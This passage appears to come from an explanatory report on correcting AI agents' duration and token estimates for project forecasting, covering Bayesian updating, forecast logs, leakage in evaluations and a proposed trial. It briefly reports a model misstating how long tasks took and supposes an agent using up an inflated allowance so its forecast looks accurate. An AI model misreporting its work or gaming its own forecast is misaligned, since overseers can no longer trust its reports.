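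*Bayesian Probabilistic Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (Khoshkonesh, Mohammadagha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises the likely duration of each activity as progress reports come in, then simulates the rest of the project many times. The system had smaller errors than both a fixed schedule and a simulation that ignored progress. But the researchers tested it on simulated projects, where they decided how durations vary and how accurate the reports are. They would not control the accuracy of reports on a real building site, where a subcontractor may say for months that work is 90% complete.

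Updating can also count the same evidence twice. Murphy tried replacing the agent's overall judgement with explicit Bayesian arithmetic. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. Software turned the two ratings into a weight:

weight = ln((rating if yes + 0.5) ÷ (rating if no + 0.5))

Ratings of 8 and 4 give a weight of 0.64, which would move a forecast from 50% to 65%. Five batches with the same ratings would move it to 96%, which is far too confident if all five repeat one news story. Murphy therefore multiplied the weights by a damping factor. The best version used a factor of 0.35, which would reduce the 96% to 75%, but it was still less accurate than letting the model judge the evidence as a whole.

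The same problem arises at a milestone. A late delivery, an unhappy client and a missed test may all result from one absent engineer, so adding a penalty for each would make the new forecast too long. Using the measured ratio for all the work so far, as in the 10-month plan, avoids this because it counts the total delay once.

### What belongs in the log?

The durations in the log should come from a clock rather than the model's own estimate. Garikaparthi found that GPT-4o reported spending 30 seconds on tasks that had run for 10 minutes. Software should also log each version of a forecast separately, because a correction fitted to one version may not work for another.

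The log should also include unfinished projects. Suppose an organisation starts 100 projects like the hospital's on the same day, each with an estimate of 10 months. After 13 months, half have finished, and their median overrun ratio is only 0.96. A correction fitted to those alone would shorten the next estimate, although the true median is 1.3. The other 50 have no final ratios yet, but all of them will be above 1.3, and standard statistical methods can use that information.

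The correction has to be specific to the model. In *rTaste*, GPT-6 Astra and three other models overestimated how likely their predicted results were, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. A correction that improved one group's forecasts would make the other's worse.

Refitting also helps only if the forecaster has a consistent bias. Murphy tried Platt scaling, the correction described earlier, on forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no statistically significant overall gain. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains. These forecasts were probabilities for yes-or-no questions, and a consistent error in estimated durations may be easier to correct.

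For long projects, the log may never record outcomes in time to correct the model that made the estimates. A project with a P50 of 13 months will often finish after the developer has replaced the model that planned it, and the new model may err differently. The model's own log is most useful for tasks that an agent repeats many times a week. Estimates for projects that take years will usually have to rely mostly on the reference class.

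### Estimates that are already too long

An uplift for optimism makes an estimate worse if the estimate was already too high. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its own running time averaged about three times the actual time, so the right correction on this record is to divide them by three. The booking system's median uplift of 1.3 would instead raise them to about 3.9 times the actual time, and the P80 uplift of 1.9 would raise them to about 5.7 times.

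The longer allowance could also change how long the agent works. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a set time. When they asked for about 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. An agent that sees an inflated allowance may use it up, much as contractors may spend a reserve they know about, and the forecast would then look accurate in the log.

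A planning tool needs a separate record for each kind of estimate. Agents tend to overestimate how many minutes a task will take and underestimate how many tokens it will use, so even one agent doing one task may need corrections in opposite directions. Human hours and completion dates also need their own records. When no record exists for a kind of estimate, it is safest to show the raw figure with a wide range and no uplift.

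### Tests on finished projects

The quickest way to fill a log would be to give a model the original documents of finished projects and compare its estimates with the outcomes. But the model may remember how the projects ended, as it probably does for the Sydney Opera House, and accurate estimates would then not be evidence of good judgement. Famous projects can still be used in a reference class, because its purpose is to supply known outcomes.

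Leaving out famous projects would not be enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how the choice of questions can give away answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model only on questions from 2021 whose answers are known by then, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 10% were trivial for a model that knew when the set was compiled.

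Testing a model only on finished projects can leave out the worst overruns. For example, a test in 2026 that uses only finished projects approved in 2023 contains none that took much more than three years, so a model that avoided long estimates would do well on it. The researcher should instead include every project approved by a certain date, whether or not it has finished.

Search tools can also leak outcomes. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020, and the engine still ranked pages about American politics highly, apparently because of what happened on that date in 2021. Some pages also carried a publication date earlier than the events they described. The official end dates of training data are unreliable too, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the official date or using only events after the model's release.

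Murphy's tests combined four defences against later information leaking into search results, including date limits, blocked websites and a second model that screened the results. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. If an agent reads 20 results for a question and leaks occur independently, there is a 26% chance that at least one contains later information, though that information may not reveal the answer.

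### A trial on new projects

A convincing trial would use projects that have just begun, so that nobody knows the outcomes. Several organisations could enrol 200 projects in total, with planned lengths of 3 to 12 months. At the start, each would write down what counts as finished, to stop teams from meeting the date by dropping features. Researchers would then seal five forecasts for every project:

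| Forecast | How to produce it |
|---|---|
| Model alone | The model reads the project description without the deadline |
| Recalled base rate | The same model first states how long similar projects usually take |
| Real cases | The same model first reads similar completed projects and their outcomes |
| Full check | Code applies past overrun ratios to the estimate from the model alone |
| Historical average | Code gives every project the average duration of similar past ones, without using a model |

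The comparison with the last forecast, the historical average, matters most. If the full check were more accurate than the model alone but no more accurate than the historical average, the organisation could use the average and leave the model out of the forecast. If the recalled base rate worked as well as the real cases, the database would be unnecessary.

Such simple methods can be hard to beat. Murphy compared four forecasting agents with a baseline that used no language model and gave the market price or the historical rate as its forecast. Only Murphy's own agent was significantly more accurate overall than the baseline. Murphy also found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in performance, so all five methods should forecast the same projects.

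The researchers should set the pass mark in advance. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) did this for predictions of which brands a model would mention, where results arrive much sooner than they do for projects. In each of its four main tests, frozen predictions had to beat a constant, the overall rate and each brand's own history on two measures of accuracy, and they passed all four tests. For projects, the researchers could require the full check to beat the historical average on both typical miss and P80 coverage.

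With 200 independent projects, a correct P80 should hold for between 74% and 86% of them. With 30 projects, the range would be 66% to 94%, too wide to expose most bad forecasts. Projects in one organisation share managers and budget cuts, so the real uncertainty would be larger. It would therefore be better to use a few projects from each of many organisations.

Researchers can score a P80 as soon as its date has passed, without waiting for the last project to finish. For the 10-month plan, that would be after 19 months. The typical miss would take longer to measure. If the worked case is a guide, about 10% of the 10-month plans would still be unfinished after 23 months.

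Sealed forecasts can show whether the check is accurate, but not whether it changes what people do. To test that, researchers could take a separate set of teams and randomly choose half to see the calculated dates and flags before committing to a deadline. They would then compare how often the two groups met their deadlines and how long the work took, since teams with later deadlines might work more slowly.

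If the organisations kept the project descriptions and outcomes private, researchers could also test later models on the same 200 projects. The outcomes would not be in those models' training data, so researchers could evaluate each new model without waiting another two years.
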